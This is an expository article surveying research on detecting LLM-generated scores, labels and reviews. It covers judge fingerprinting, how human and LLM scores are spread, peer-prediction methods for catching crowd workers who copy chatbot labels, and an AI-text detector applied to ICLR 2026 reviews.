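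Li and colleagues did not test J-Detector against people trying to hide their use of an LLM, so their results don't show how quickly its accuracy would fall. Organisers could try to recover some of the lost evidence by asking for more scores or using a finer scale, but every honest reviewer would then have a longer form to fill in, and the extra scores would help only where people and LLMs score differently.

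## Evaluative Fingerprints: recognising which model gave the scores

J-Detector separates LLM judges from human ones, and scores can also be used to identify which LLM did the judging. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser (2026) had nine LLM judges each score the same 120 video-based items in three separate runs, for a total of 3,240 evaluations. The judges used a rubric with a separate score for each criterion. They hardly agreed with one another, yet a classifier given only the rubric scores identified the right judge 77.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

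### Low agreement and recognisable judges

Nasser measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In a common version, Dₒ is the average squared gap between two scores for the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared gap between any two scores in the whole pool. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree exactly on every item. It is 0 when scores for the same item differ as much, on average, as scores from the whole pool, and negative when they differ more. Nasser's judges had an alpha of 0.042 overall and a negative alpha on two dimensions.

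A difference in severity alone can make alpha negative. Suppose one judge gives four essays 2, 3, 2 and 3, and another gives them 4, 5, 4 and 5. Both judges rank the essays identically, but the squared gap for every essay is 4, while two scores drawn at random from all eight have an average squared gap of 2.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.40. Anyone who knows these two judges can also tell from a single score which one gave it, because the first gives only 2s and 3s and the second only 4s and 5s.

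Low agreement and easy identification can therefore have the same cause. Nasser makes the stronger claim that each judge has its own stable theory of quality. Some of the differences may reflect such theories, since the judges differed in how much they emphasised each dimension as well as in harshness. Alpha can't confirm this, because it falls when a judge adds a point to every score as well as when a judge has different standards. It also drops towards zero when the items differ little in quality.

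Recognising a judge also requires its scores to be repeatable. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found low agreement between repeated scores from the same LLM. Nasser's judges, however, were consistent with themselves, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a test–retest reliability above 0.95 in two judges that companies use in production. Newer models may be more consistent, although the three studies also differ in their tasks.

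If a classifier trains on two of a judge's runs on an item and is tested on the third, it may only be matching near-copies. A fair test keeps all runs of an item together, in either the training data or the test data.

Accuracy rose to 89.9% when Nasser added features for each judge's harshness, stability across runs and use of evidence, such as whether the evidence it cites is valid. Someone who has only a completed score form can't calculate most of these features, so 77.1% is the better guide to accuracy on bare scores.

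### Naming a model and spotting a machine

All 3,240 evaluations came from the nine LLMs, so the accuracy figures measure how well a classifier tells LLM judges apart, not how well it tells them from people. Because a classifier trained on nine judges can only output one of those nine, it would attribute a strict teacher's marks to whichever LLM marks most like that teacher.

Large differences between LLMs could make it harder to detect whether any LLM gave a score, because a detector would have fewer shared traits to look for in unfamiliar models. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of LLMs that assess the risk posed by merchants, found that the models' overall scoring bias ranged from −0.33 to +0.77 points. It contrasts this spread with earlier research in which more than seventy models wrote noticeably similar text. If both findings hold more widely, text detectors can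 look for a pattern shared across models, which may not exist in scores. That would fit with J-Detector being less accurate when the judgments came from a mixture of LLMs.

### How human and LLM scores are spread

LLMs may share a tendency to use less of the scale than people do. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared human and LLM ratings of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. Human ratings had a mean of 5.13 and a variance of 1.46. Four LLM systems had higher means, from 5.81 to 6.40, and lower variances, from 0.10 to 0.26. A typical human rating was therefore about 1.2 points from the human mean, while a typical LLM rating was 0.3 to 0.5 points from that system's mean.

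However, a small classifier produced the ratings in this comparison, not the LLMs themselves. Each LLM wrote advice about a paper, and the classifier turned that advice, together with the paper's abstract and contributions, into a rating. The published examples include ratings such as 6.74, which look like averages of whole-number scores weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Such averages vary less than the whole-number scores people enter on a form, so GUIDE probably exaggerates the difference.

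Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, asked LLMs for the ratings directly. Five models wrote 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, using a longer and a shorter prompt. One of the five, OpenReviewer, is a small model that its developers had trained further on real reviews. The table covers the longer prompt. Its last two columns give the total variation distance from human reviewers, calculated from the published share of each score. (Żurawicki and colleagues use the same name for the plain sum of the differences, which is twice as large.)

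| Judge | Share of ratings that are 8 | Distance from human ratings | Distance from human confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 10.5% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.6% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.1% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 8.7% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| OpenReviewer | 12.4% | 0.05 | 0.42 |

DeepSeek gave most papers an 8, but it also gave 14.6% of them a 2, which people gave only 1% of the time. People most often gave a 5 or 6. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5's ratings were distributed most like human ratings, and OpenReviewer's were closer still. Given these differences, a detector that sees a single rating can have a true positive rate at most 10 percentage points above its false positive rate for GPT-5, and at most 63 points above it for DeepSeek.

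Comparing GPT-5's ratings with those of a paper's other reviewers would not help much either. Alpha among human reviewers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. When Żurawicki and colleagues added GPT-5 to the human panels, alpha was 0.36 and 0.26, so GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as much as another person would have.

The confidence scores are more revealing. People rated their own confidence at 1 or 2 out of 5 in almost 9% of reviews, but no model did so in more than about 0.2%. GPT-5 entered a 4 in 96.7% of its reviews, while people did so in 46.0%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that confidence was J-Detector's most influential feature on NeurIPS reviews. A confidence of 1 or 2 is good evidence of a human reviewer, but a run of 4s is weak evidence of an LLM, because someone who reviews only papers in their own field might also enter a 4 every time.

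These distances are approximate. Żurawicki and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "human" reviews may involve LLMs, which would make the two groups look more alike. They also pool years with different rating scales. NeurIPS, for example, moved to a 1-to-6 scale in 2025.

In a clinical task, LLM scores did move towards the middle. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested four models on the clock drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock showing a given time and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5. The 597 drawings included about 100 at each score. All four models tended to give a 1 where the clinician gave a 0, and a 4 where the clinician gave a 5. Any imprecise judge will show some of this, because errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, but image classifiers trained on the clinicians' scores faced the same limit and came much closer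 to the clinicians' distribution. GPT-5 still avoided the extremes after the researchers gave it 30 scored examples, five for each score, and also after they removed the clinical terms from its instructions.

Evidence on essays is mostly about agreement between scorers, which is little guide to the spread of scores. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM and expert scores on 48 practice essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large gaps more than small ones. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.68 with a single prompt. An LLM can do well on this measure and still avoid extreme scores, since marking a 6 as a 5 lowers kappa only slightly.

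Newer models also differ widely. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the sets that other models had chosen an average of 3.5, and Mistral Large 3 gave them an average of 6.0. Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores in every dimension, while the other eight judges used more of the scale.

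None of these studies supports a single signature of LLM judging. Generous ratings are common when LLMs review papers, but much less so with GPT-5 and OpenReviewer than with the others. DeepSeek's ratings went to 2 and 8, while the clock scores moved away from the extremes. A preference for long answers, one of the biases that Li and colleagues use, may also be too weak to help in some settings. *Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 in all its judges when they compared pairs of answers under one rubric. Two judges had a position bias above 0.10, meaning that the order of the answers affected the verdict. An investigator who has recorded the order could look for that bias instead.

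The lack of low confidence scores is the best candidate for a shared trait, since all five models in PRAIB have it. It is useful only where the form asks for confidence, and a person can hide it by changing one number. A detector can still use regularities in one setting, as J-Detector does on NeurIPS reviews, but there is little reason to expect those regularities to hold for essays or clock drawings.

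### Recognising a model by what it selects

A judge can also leave a pattern in what it chooses. Before the rating experiment, Chae and colleagues gave each of the ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ideas and asked it 30 times to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. The models wrote no story text, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording.

A simple classifier compared each selection with the other 299, found the five most similar, and predicted the model that had produced most of those five. It was right for 152 of the 300 selections (50.7%), compared with 10% by chance.

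Accuracy varied widely between models. The classifier recognised all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 and all 30 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only three by Mistral Large 3. Two GPT-5.5 selections shared about 11 or 12 of their 20 ideas on average, while two by Mistral shared fewer than three, compared with two for random selections. Mistral's choices varied so much that there was almost no pattern to recognise.

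Even for GPT-5.5, a match was weak evidence. The classifier attributed 67 selections to GPT-5.5, but more than half of them (37) came from other models.

No people took part in the selection task, so it doesn't show whether human choices look different. Choosing 20 ideas from 200 also provides far more information than a score from 1 to 10. The result is most relevant to labelling jobs in which workers pick items from long lists, where a detector could use the choices along with any scores.

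### When the prompt, scale or model changes

A fingerprint is useful only if it persists through the changes that users make. In PRAIB, switching prompts altered most of them. DeepSeek's second peak at 2 disappeared under the shorter prompt, and 93.1% of its ratings were 8s. Qwen gave 36.4% of papers a 9, up from 1.5%. GPT-5 was the only model whose ratings of individual papers agreed meaningfully across the two prompts, with an alpha of 0.76 at ICLR and 0.47 at NeurIPS. OpenReviewer's overall distribution barely moved, but its ratings of individual papers did not agree across prompts. After a prompt change, a detector might therefore still recognise OpenReviewer from its overall distribution, even if it can't from its ratings of particular papers.

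Small additions to a prompt can also change the scores. Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story ideas was either their own selection or another language model's, regardless of who had chosen it. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, relative to the "other" label.

How a user divides the task also affects the scores. Stureborg and colleagues found that when an LLM scores several attributes together, some scores influence others. Requesting each score separately may therefore weaken the links between attributes that make LLM judgments recognisable. Jordan and colleagues had separate copies of Gemma 3 12B score different aspects of each essay before another copy set the overall mark. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.68 to 0.81 with the same underlying model.

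Part of a score pattern may come from the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that predicted an LLM's pass-or-fail verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. Some criteria are easier to meet, and human verdicts would probably be partly predictable too, so this result alone doesn't show a fault in the judge. The researchers also gave the judge pairs of answers to the same question, one written to meet the criterion and one to break it. The verdict changed in only 37.7% of the pairs. An LLM wrote the answers, so some pairs may have been faulty, and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. A stronger judge might follow the answers more closely.

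Changing the rating scale measurably changes the scores that newer models give. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five LLMs to score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, which differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these features. Scores moved by about 0.10 on average, equivalent to almost a full point on a scale from 1 to 10. When they divided the range into low, middle and high, about 20% of texts changed category. Detailed rubrics did not reduce the effect.

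Some of this movement comes from rounding. Switching between decimals and whole numbers moved scores by 0.146 on three-point scales and by 0.078 on 21-point scales. The effect also depended on the task. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts changed category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Jo and colleagues point out that scale design also affects human ratings. A detector trained on one form would therefore need new scores from both people and LLMs before anyone used it on another.

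Model updates can change a fingerprint even if everything else stays the same. Nasser's classifier could tell GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 with 99.6% accuracy, so two models from the same developer can score very differently. GPT-5 passed 81% of the clock drawings that clinicians had scored as unimpaired, while GPT-5.4 passed only 45%. A detector trained on GPT-5's scores could easily fail to recognise scores from GPT-5.4.

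These limits matter less to a customer checking whether a supplier uses the promised model. The customer can run that model on some of the same items, with the same prompt, rubric and scale, and compare the scores. A conference organiser who suspects a reviewer of using an LLM usually knows neither the model nor the prompt, and would have to recognise the LLM's scores without this comparison.

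## Paid labellers: finding copied LLM answers by comparing workers

To recognise a model by its scoring habits, an investigator needs earlier scores from that model. Someone who buys labels can do without those scores by comparing workers with one another and with an LLM, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their method needs no training examples or known correct answers. In tests with simulated cheaters, its average AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the task and the LLM.

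### Scoring workers without an answer key

When a worker says which of two chatbot answers they prefer, the buyer can't mark the choice right or wrong. Peer prediction instead scores workers on how their answers relate to those of their peers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward honest reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2026) applies it to evaluating and training LLMs on tasks where reliable answers are scarce.

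The simplest rule gives a worker a point for each match with a peer. But if only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who answers "not toxic" every time without reading will match nearly everyone. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues developed in 2016, removes this reward. It adds a point when two workers give the same answer to the same question, and subtracts a point when the first worker's answer matches the second worker's answer to a different question. Someone who always answers "not toxic" matches equally often in both comparisons and scores about zero. Careful workers score above zero because their answers match more often on the same comment than on different comments.

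### When workers share a shortcut

Workers' answers can also change together because they all judge the same superficial features. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. Length, formatting and grammar are visible at a glance, so students who grade on grammar alone will agree with one another without following the essays' arguments. Gao and colleagues prove that a scoring rule based only on the students' reports can't guarantee that each student earns the most by grading carefully, unless its designer knows in advance how the students' information is distributed.

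Peer prediction may pay workers more for taking a shortcut than for grading carefully. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) explains that this happens if grades based on grammar agree more closely than careful ones.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three in which participants reported truthfully. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews another, in which Mechanical Turk workers played a very simple version of the game over many rounds. They soon learned to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid better. Participants with no financial reason to tell the truth were more honest.

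Zhang and colleagues treat an LLM's labels as a shortcut of this kind. Two workers who don't know each other but paste their questions into the same chatbot may agree more often than two who read every comment.

### Grouping questions by the LLM's label

To give workers no credit for copying an LLM, the buyer first has an LLM label the questions, then groups them by that label. Within each group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with a peer on the same question and loses a point when their answer to one question matches a peer's answer to a different one. The final score is the average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the questions.

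Suppose, using invented numbers, that the buyer's LLM calls 100 of 200 comments toxic. Ana and Ben read carefully, and each calls 70 of those 100 toxic. They both say yes to 60 of the 100 and both say no to 20, so they agree on 80%. If we compare Ana's answer on one of the 100 comments with Ben's answer on another, both say yes 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say no 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58% of the time. Ana's score with Ben is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

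Carl copies his answers from the same LLM. Its output varies slightly between runs, so he says yes to 90 of the 100 comments, and his ten noes are unrelated to Ben's answers. He agrees with Ben 66% of the time on the same comment (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 66% of the time across different comments, so his score is zero.

The table assumes the same figures, with the labels swapped, for the 100 comments that the LLM called harmless. Its ungrouped score is ordinary correlated agreement over all 200 comments, where any two workers' labels on different comments match half the time.

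| Pair | Agree on the same comment | Ungrouped score | Agree across comments in a group | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 80% | 0.30 | 58% | 0.22 |
| A copier and a careful worker | 66% | 0.16 | 66% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 82% | 0.32 | 82% | 0 |

Without grouping, two copiers compared with each other score higher than two careful workers do. Once copiers make up about 47% of the crowd in this example, the average copier outscores the average careful worker. With grouping, copiers score zero however many there are. Careful workers' scores fall as copying spreads, because comparisons with copiers score zero, but they stay above zero as long as some of their peers are careful too.

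With more than two possible answers, exact matches are too strict a test. On a five-point preference scale, a 3 and a 4 both favour the second answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate, for each pair of answers h and l within the group that the LLM labelled z:

Δ(h, l | z) = P(h, l | z) − P(h | z) · P(l | z)

The first term is how often the two answers occur together on the same question, and the second is how often they would by chance. The pair counts as agreement if Δ is positive. The buyer has to estimate these frequencies from the workers' answers, including those of cheaters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a distorted estimate can't raise anyone's expected score above what it would be if every worker were honest, but only if the buyer's LLM labels account for everything that the copied labels share with one another and with the truth.

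### What has to be true for it to work

The calculation for Carl assumed that his labels differed from those of the buyer's LLM only by random noise. In practice, two runs of an LLM may differ from a third on the same items, or on items where people also disagree with it. The method can tolerate some of this. It works if, once the label from the buyer's LLM is known, agreement beyond chance is still higher between two humans than between an LLM and a human or between two LLMs.

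Zhang and colleagues measure that remaining agreement between two sets of answers, A and B, as

I(A; B | Z) = Σ P(z) · Σ |P(a, b | z) − P(a | z) · P(b | z)|

where Z is the buyer's LLM label. The inner sum runs over all pairs of answers and the outer one over the groups. For Ana and Ben it is 0.44, twice their score of 0.22. (Zhang and colleagues treat the two quantities as equal, but a constant factor of two doesn't change any ranking of workers.) If I is largest for two humans, working honestly on every question earns a higher expected score than copying or guessing on some of them.

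To test the condition, the researchers had five LLMs (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, and small models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families) label every question three times. They used one set of labels as the buyer's and the other two as copiers'. When the copier and the buyer used the same LLM, two humans always had more remaining agreement than the LLM and a human. This was true even for GPT-4 on preference questions, where its labels had originally been more closely associated with human labels than two experts' labels were with each other.

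Two humans also had more remaining agreement than two LLMs in 99 of 100 combinations of models and tasks. The exception was on the preference questions, where two GPT-4 copiers had 0.256 and two humans had 0.225. The gap was small for GPT-3.5 on toxicity, where two copiers had 0.161 and two humans had 0.167.

### Tests with simulated cheaters

The toxicity data consist of 3,459 comments posted under political news on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit in August 2021. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each comment on three yes-or-no tasks: whether it was hateful, whether it was offensive and whether it was toxic. The preference data contain 10,461 pairs of LLM answers. Two ordinary labellers and two experts from Prolific rated each pair from 0 (clear preference for the first answer) to 4 (clear preference for the second).

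Nobody knows which of these workers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated all of them as honest and replaced a random share with artificial cheaters. Up to 20% became copiers, who submitted an LLM's label for every question, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten.

The comparison included two older approaches besides correlated agreement. Simple agreement counts matches with peers. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the correct answers from the workers' labels, uses them to estimate each worker's error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The table gives the average AUROC when the copiers and the buyer all use GPT-4. One trial in ten fell below the figure in brackets.

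| Task | Simple agreement | EM | Correlated agreement | Grouped by LLM label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preference | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Grouping made a large difference only on the preference data. On that data, each of the other three methods had trials with an AUROC well below 0.5, in which it rated cheaters as more reliable than the original workers. On the three toxicity tasks, grouping improved on ordinary correlated agreement by 0.01 or 0.02.

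The preference result also comes from the only combination that fails the condition. Detection still worked, probably because at most a fifth of the workers were copiers, so most comparisons were with someone who hadn't copied. If nearly everyone had copied GPT-4, the copiers would have outscored the few careful workers left.

With the other four LLMs, the gain on the toxicity tasks was often larger. For copiers who used Gemma, AUROC on the offensiveness task rose from 0.78 to 0.90. On preferences, however, EM did as well as grouping or better with all four, reaching 0.97 against 0.93 when copiers used Phi. These weaker models may give such unusual preferences that their copiers stand out anyway. Grouping came first or tied for first in fifteen of the twenty combinations of task and LLM. Its main advantage is that it never did very badly, with a lowest average of 0.78, compared with 0.68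 for EM and 0.67 for correlated agreement.

The buyer needs to run an LLM on only some of the questions. Having it label half of them was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in every case except GPT-3.5 on hatefulness, and 20% was enough where human and LLM labels differed clearly.

These AUROC figures cover the three types of cheater together, so they don't show how well the method finds copiers in particular. Even an AUROC of 0.85 could lead to many false accusations, because a random cheater looks more honest than a random original worker in 15% of comparisons. Some original workers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these workers were real cheaters and that others had unusually hard questions. Chance alone would also typically move a score in the example above by 0.07 or 0.08 for a worker who answered 73 questions, the average in the toxicity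 data.

Sincere workers with unusual views may also be wrongly flagged. Someone who finds a slur toxic when most of their peers don't will agree with them less, and the method can't distinguish this from carelessness. The published results don't include the share of cheaters caught at a low false positive rate, which a buyer would need to know before acting on a score. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs, so a wrong flag could lead to an honest worker being fired.

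### Copiers who use another model or mix in their own judgment

A buyer rarely knows which chatbot a worker uses. When Zhang and colleagues used one LLM for the buyer and another for the copier, the copier's labels often kept far more agreement with human labels than random answers would. They suggest scoring each worker once for every LLM on a list of candidates and keeping the lowest score, since a copier should do badly on at least one. This worked best overall in a test where copiers chose randomly between two LLMs, but the buyer knew both. The test doesn't cover copiers whose model is missing from the list. A longer list also makes honest workers more likely to get a low score by chance.

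The copiers in these experiments also used the buyer's prompt. A real worker would write their own prompt or just paste in the question, which could change the labels.

Copying only some answers weakens the signal in proportion. In the earlier example, a worker who copied a random half of their answers would score 0.11 with a careful peer, halfway between Ana and Carl. Honest work still scores higher, but a buyer would find this worker harder to pick out. The simulation didn't test this case, since its copiers copied every answer.

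Workers can score higher by combining their own judgment with an LLM's than by honestly reporting their own. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a constructed case, and the following is an extreme version of it. The buyer's LLM has given a group of comments the same label. On half of them, two workers and both of their chatbots answer no. On the other half, the first worker and both chatbots answer yes, but the second worker answers yes only half the time. If the workers report their own views, they agree on 75% of the comments and on 50% across different comments, so their score is the difference, 0.25. If each answers yes whenever either they or their chatbot would, they agree on every comment and score 0.5.

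Zhang and colleagues regard such blending strategies as too complicated for people trying to save effort. Deliberate blending is probably rare, but a worker who glances at a chatbot's answer before deciding also produces a mixture, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that LLM suggestions shift workers' labels strongly towards the model's. Stronger conditions would protect against every kind of blending, but they did not hold in Zhang and colleagues' data because separate runs of an LLM stayed correlated even after grouping.

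Workers could also switch to a shortcut unrelated to LLMs. If two workers call a comment toxic whenever it contains a swear word, they agree on every comment, and grouping the comments by the LLM's label removes only the part of their agreement that the LLM shares. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), which proposes a peer-prediction method for rankings, acknowledges this weakness too, noting that people ranking peer reviews could coordinate on the authors' institutions and ignore the quality of the reviews.

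### Newer models and easier tasks

The five LLMs in these tests are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested thirteen LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers each labelled 100 texts per study without conferring, using the same instructions as the LLMs.

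In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with one another, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and the twelve LLMs other than Mistral 7B agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, alpha was 0.28 among the researchers and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same twelve LLMs. Mistral 7B is also one of the five models Zhang and colleagues used. A group of 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the newer LLMs did.

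This doesn't prove that the method would fail with newer models. Nakamura and colleagues measure overall agreement, but the condition is about the agreement that remains after grouping. GPT-4 did well on overall agreement when labelling preferences, without violating the human–LLM part of the condition. Whether the method works depends on how similar an LLM's labels are from one run to the next. If two runs give almost identical labels, the buyer's run accounts for nearly everything a copier submits, and the copier scores about zero even if the labels look human. If separate runs differed as much as separate people do, and in the same places, a copier would be indistinguishable from another careful worker.

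The newer models tend to give similar labels. On texts where the three researchers were unanimous, disagreement among the thirteen LLMs averaged about 0.08, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 0.5 for an even split. Zhang and colleagues expected copiers using different LLMs to show up as outliers under older methods such as EM, which seems less likely if the LLMs mostly agree. But guessing the wrong model would also do a buyer less harm, because any good LLM would give similar labels.

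A harder problem arises when the LLM's answers account for everything that people agree on. Suppose workers are asked whether a sentence mentions a country, and both they and the LLM are always right. Within each group of questions that share an LLM answer, every worker gives the same answer, so two workers' answers match 100% of the time, whether they are compared on the same question or on different ones. Careful workers then score zero, as copiers do. For a factual task the buyer may not mind, since the labels are correct either way.

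Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward shared human mistakes if LLMs become better than people at a task. For example, two workers who miss the same sarcastic remark gain a point if the LLM understood it. That is acceptable for a study of how people read comments, but not for one that needs accurate labels.

### Checking against trusted answers

When the buyer has access to trusted graders, Gao and colleagues instead recommend comparing a random share of each worker's answers with a trusted grader's and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Workers then gain nothing by coordinating. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a condition met by the peer-prediction methods they examined, such spot checks need fewer trusted grades than combining peer prediction with trusted grades.

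Accurate LLMs make ordinary spot checks less useful as an incentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse workers who review an AI assistant's suggestions and can accept them without checking them. If the assistant is wrong once in 100 questions, careful review improves at most one answer in 100, so a reward for correct answers hardly depends on effort. They prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the pay needed to keep workers attentive grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. Under more sophisticated payment formulas, including ones that reward agreement with other workers, the required pay also grows without limit as p approaches zero.

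Their solution is to plant questions on which the assistant's suggestion is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for correcting it. In the simplest version of their model, a worker's effort equals the share of planted questions times the value of the bonus. If 5% of questions are planted and the bonus is worth 10 units, effort is 0.5, and the worker corrects half of the assistant's real mistakes, however many there are.

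A buyer can't plant errors in a chatbot that workers consult secretly. Yin and colleagues' alternative is to add questions that LLMs are known to get wrong, although this makes the questions less representative of the task. Both methods require known correct answers, which questions about personal preference don't have.

### Evidence from real platforms

Most research on how often workers use LLMs concerns written answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used an LLM to summarise abstracts. They cautioned that the figure might not apply to tasks less suited to LLMs, and using an LLM saves a worker much less typing when the task is to choose between two buttons than when it is to write a summary.

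*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for respondents who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. In a five-minute survey on Prolific, 8% met the combined criteria. A single copy or paste is weak evidence, since 30.7% of all responses included at least one. A labeller who clicks on an answer has nothing to paste, so the only possible trace is the copied question.

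Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, and these researchers also relied heavily on text to detect LLM use. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed LLM use. Of those 44, 28 cited an AI-like style, 28 cited unusually fast completion, and 14 cited close similarity between workers' answers. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions because of such signs. Speed and similarity can also be measured for bare labels, but a fast worker may just be careless.

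Fully automated workers seem less common so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of several survey platforms that found little evidence of AI agents except on Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the responses. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, put the rate elsewhere at 1% or less. Prolific has a commercial interest in that finding, but Bradley also acknowledged that real LLM agents matched or beat the average person on nearly every quality measure in the survey. A person who reads the questions and copies a chatbot's answers would not count as an agent in such a study.

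None of these studies tests the grouping method, and Zhang and colleagues tried it only on simulated cheaters. A buyer could run a fairer test by asking a random share of workers to use any chatbot in any way they like, then checking whether the method can identify them from the scores. The copiers' models and prompts would vary as they do in practice, and the buyer would still know who had copied.

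### Extending the comparison to reviews

Zhang and colleagues also adapted their method to peer review, where two reviewers rarely write anything that matches exactly. They had GPT-4 convert each review into 19 numbers, one for each aspect of a paper, such as novelty or experiment design. A positive comment on an aspect became 1, a negative one −1, and no comment 0. This discards the wording, so a review rewritten by an AI should get roughly the same numbers as the original.

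A list of 19 numbers has too many possible values for grouping to work, so the researchers treated each review as an arrow in 19-dimensional space. They removed the part that pointed in the same direction as an LLM's review of the same paper, then measured how closely the remaining parts of two reviewers' arrows lined up. If both reviewers criticise the experiments and the LLM doesn't, that shared criticism remains after the subtraction.

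They tested this on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with simulated cheaters among 188 artificial reviewers who each had five or eight papers. Removing the LLM's direction identified cheaters better than comparing the full reviews. It was also more dependable than flagging reviewers for similarity to the LLM, which worked well or badly depending on how many cheaters answered at random. However, the method's mathematical guarantees don't apply to reviews, and human reviewers agree so little that only a weak signal remains after the LLM's direction is removed.

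## ICLR 2026: a text detector applied to 75,800 reviews

Written comments give a detector far more information than scores do, and ICLR posts its reviews online, so outsiders can analyze them all. In November 2025, several authors with papers under review for ICLR 2026 complained that an LLM had written the reviews they had received. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who suspected some of the reviews of his own work, offered a bounty for an analysis of the whole set. Pangram Labs, which sells AI text detection, took up the offer. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the company's detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews.

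ICLR let reviewers use LLMs for spelling and grammar if they disclosed it. According to Emi, having an LLM write the whole review could break the conference's Code of Ethics, because the reviewer would be presenting an outside opinion as their own and sharing a confidential paper. The conference therefore needed to know whether the reviewer or an LLM had judged each paper, but Pangram's labels apply only to the review's wording.

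Pangram also had a commercial interest in a high count. It sells its detector to universities, schools and businesses, and Emi ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. However, the company published its labels for all the reviews, so other researchers could check them.

### How the detector grades a review

Pangram screened the reviews with EditLens, a model that estimates how heavily an LLM has edited a text. To train it, Thai, Emi and colleagues (*EditLens*, 2025) collected product reviews, news articles, stories and educational web pages that people wrote before modern chatbots existed. Three LLMs wrote a counterpart to each text and also edited the originals, following instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive.

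The researchers then measured how much each edited text differed from its original. One measure converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. The other counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. They then trained a language model to predict this difference from the edited text alone, since conference organizers don't have reviewers' first drafts.

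Suppose a reviewer writes "the experiments is too small to convince me". If an LLM only corrects the grammar, the distance is close to 0. If it turns the remark into a paragraph about limited empirical validation, the distance is much larger, and EditLens should give the paragraph a higher score. For ICLR, Pangram used thresholds to convert the scores into five categories: fully human-written, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated.

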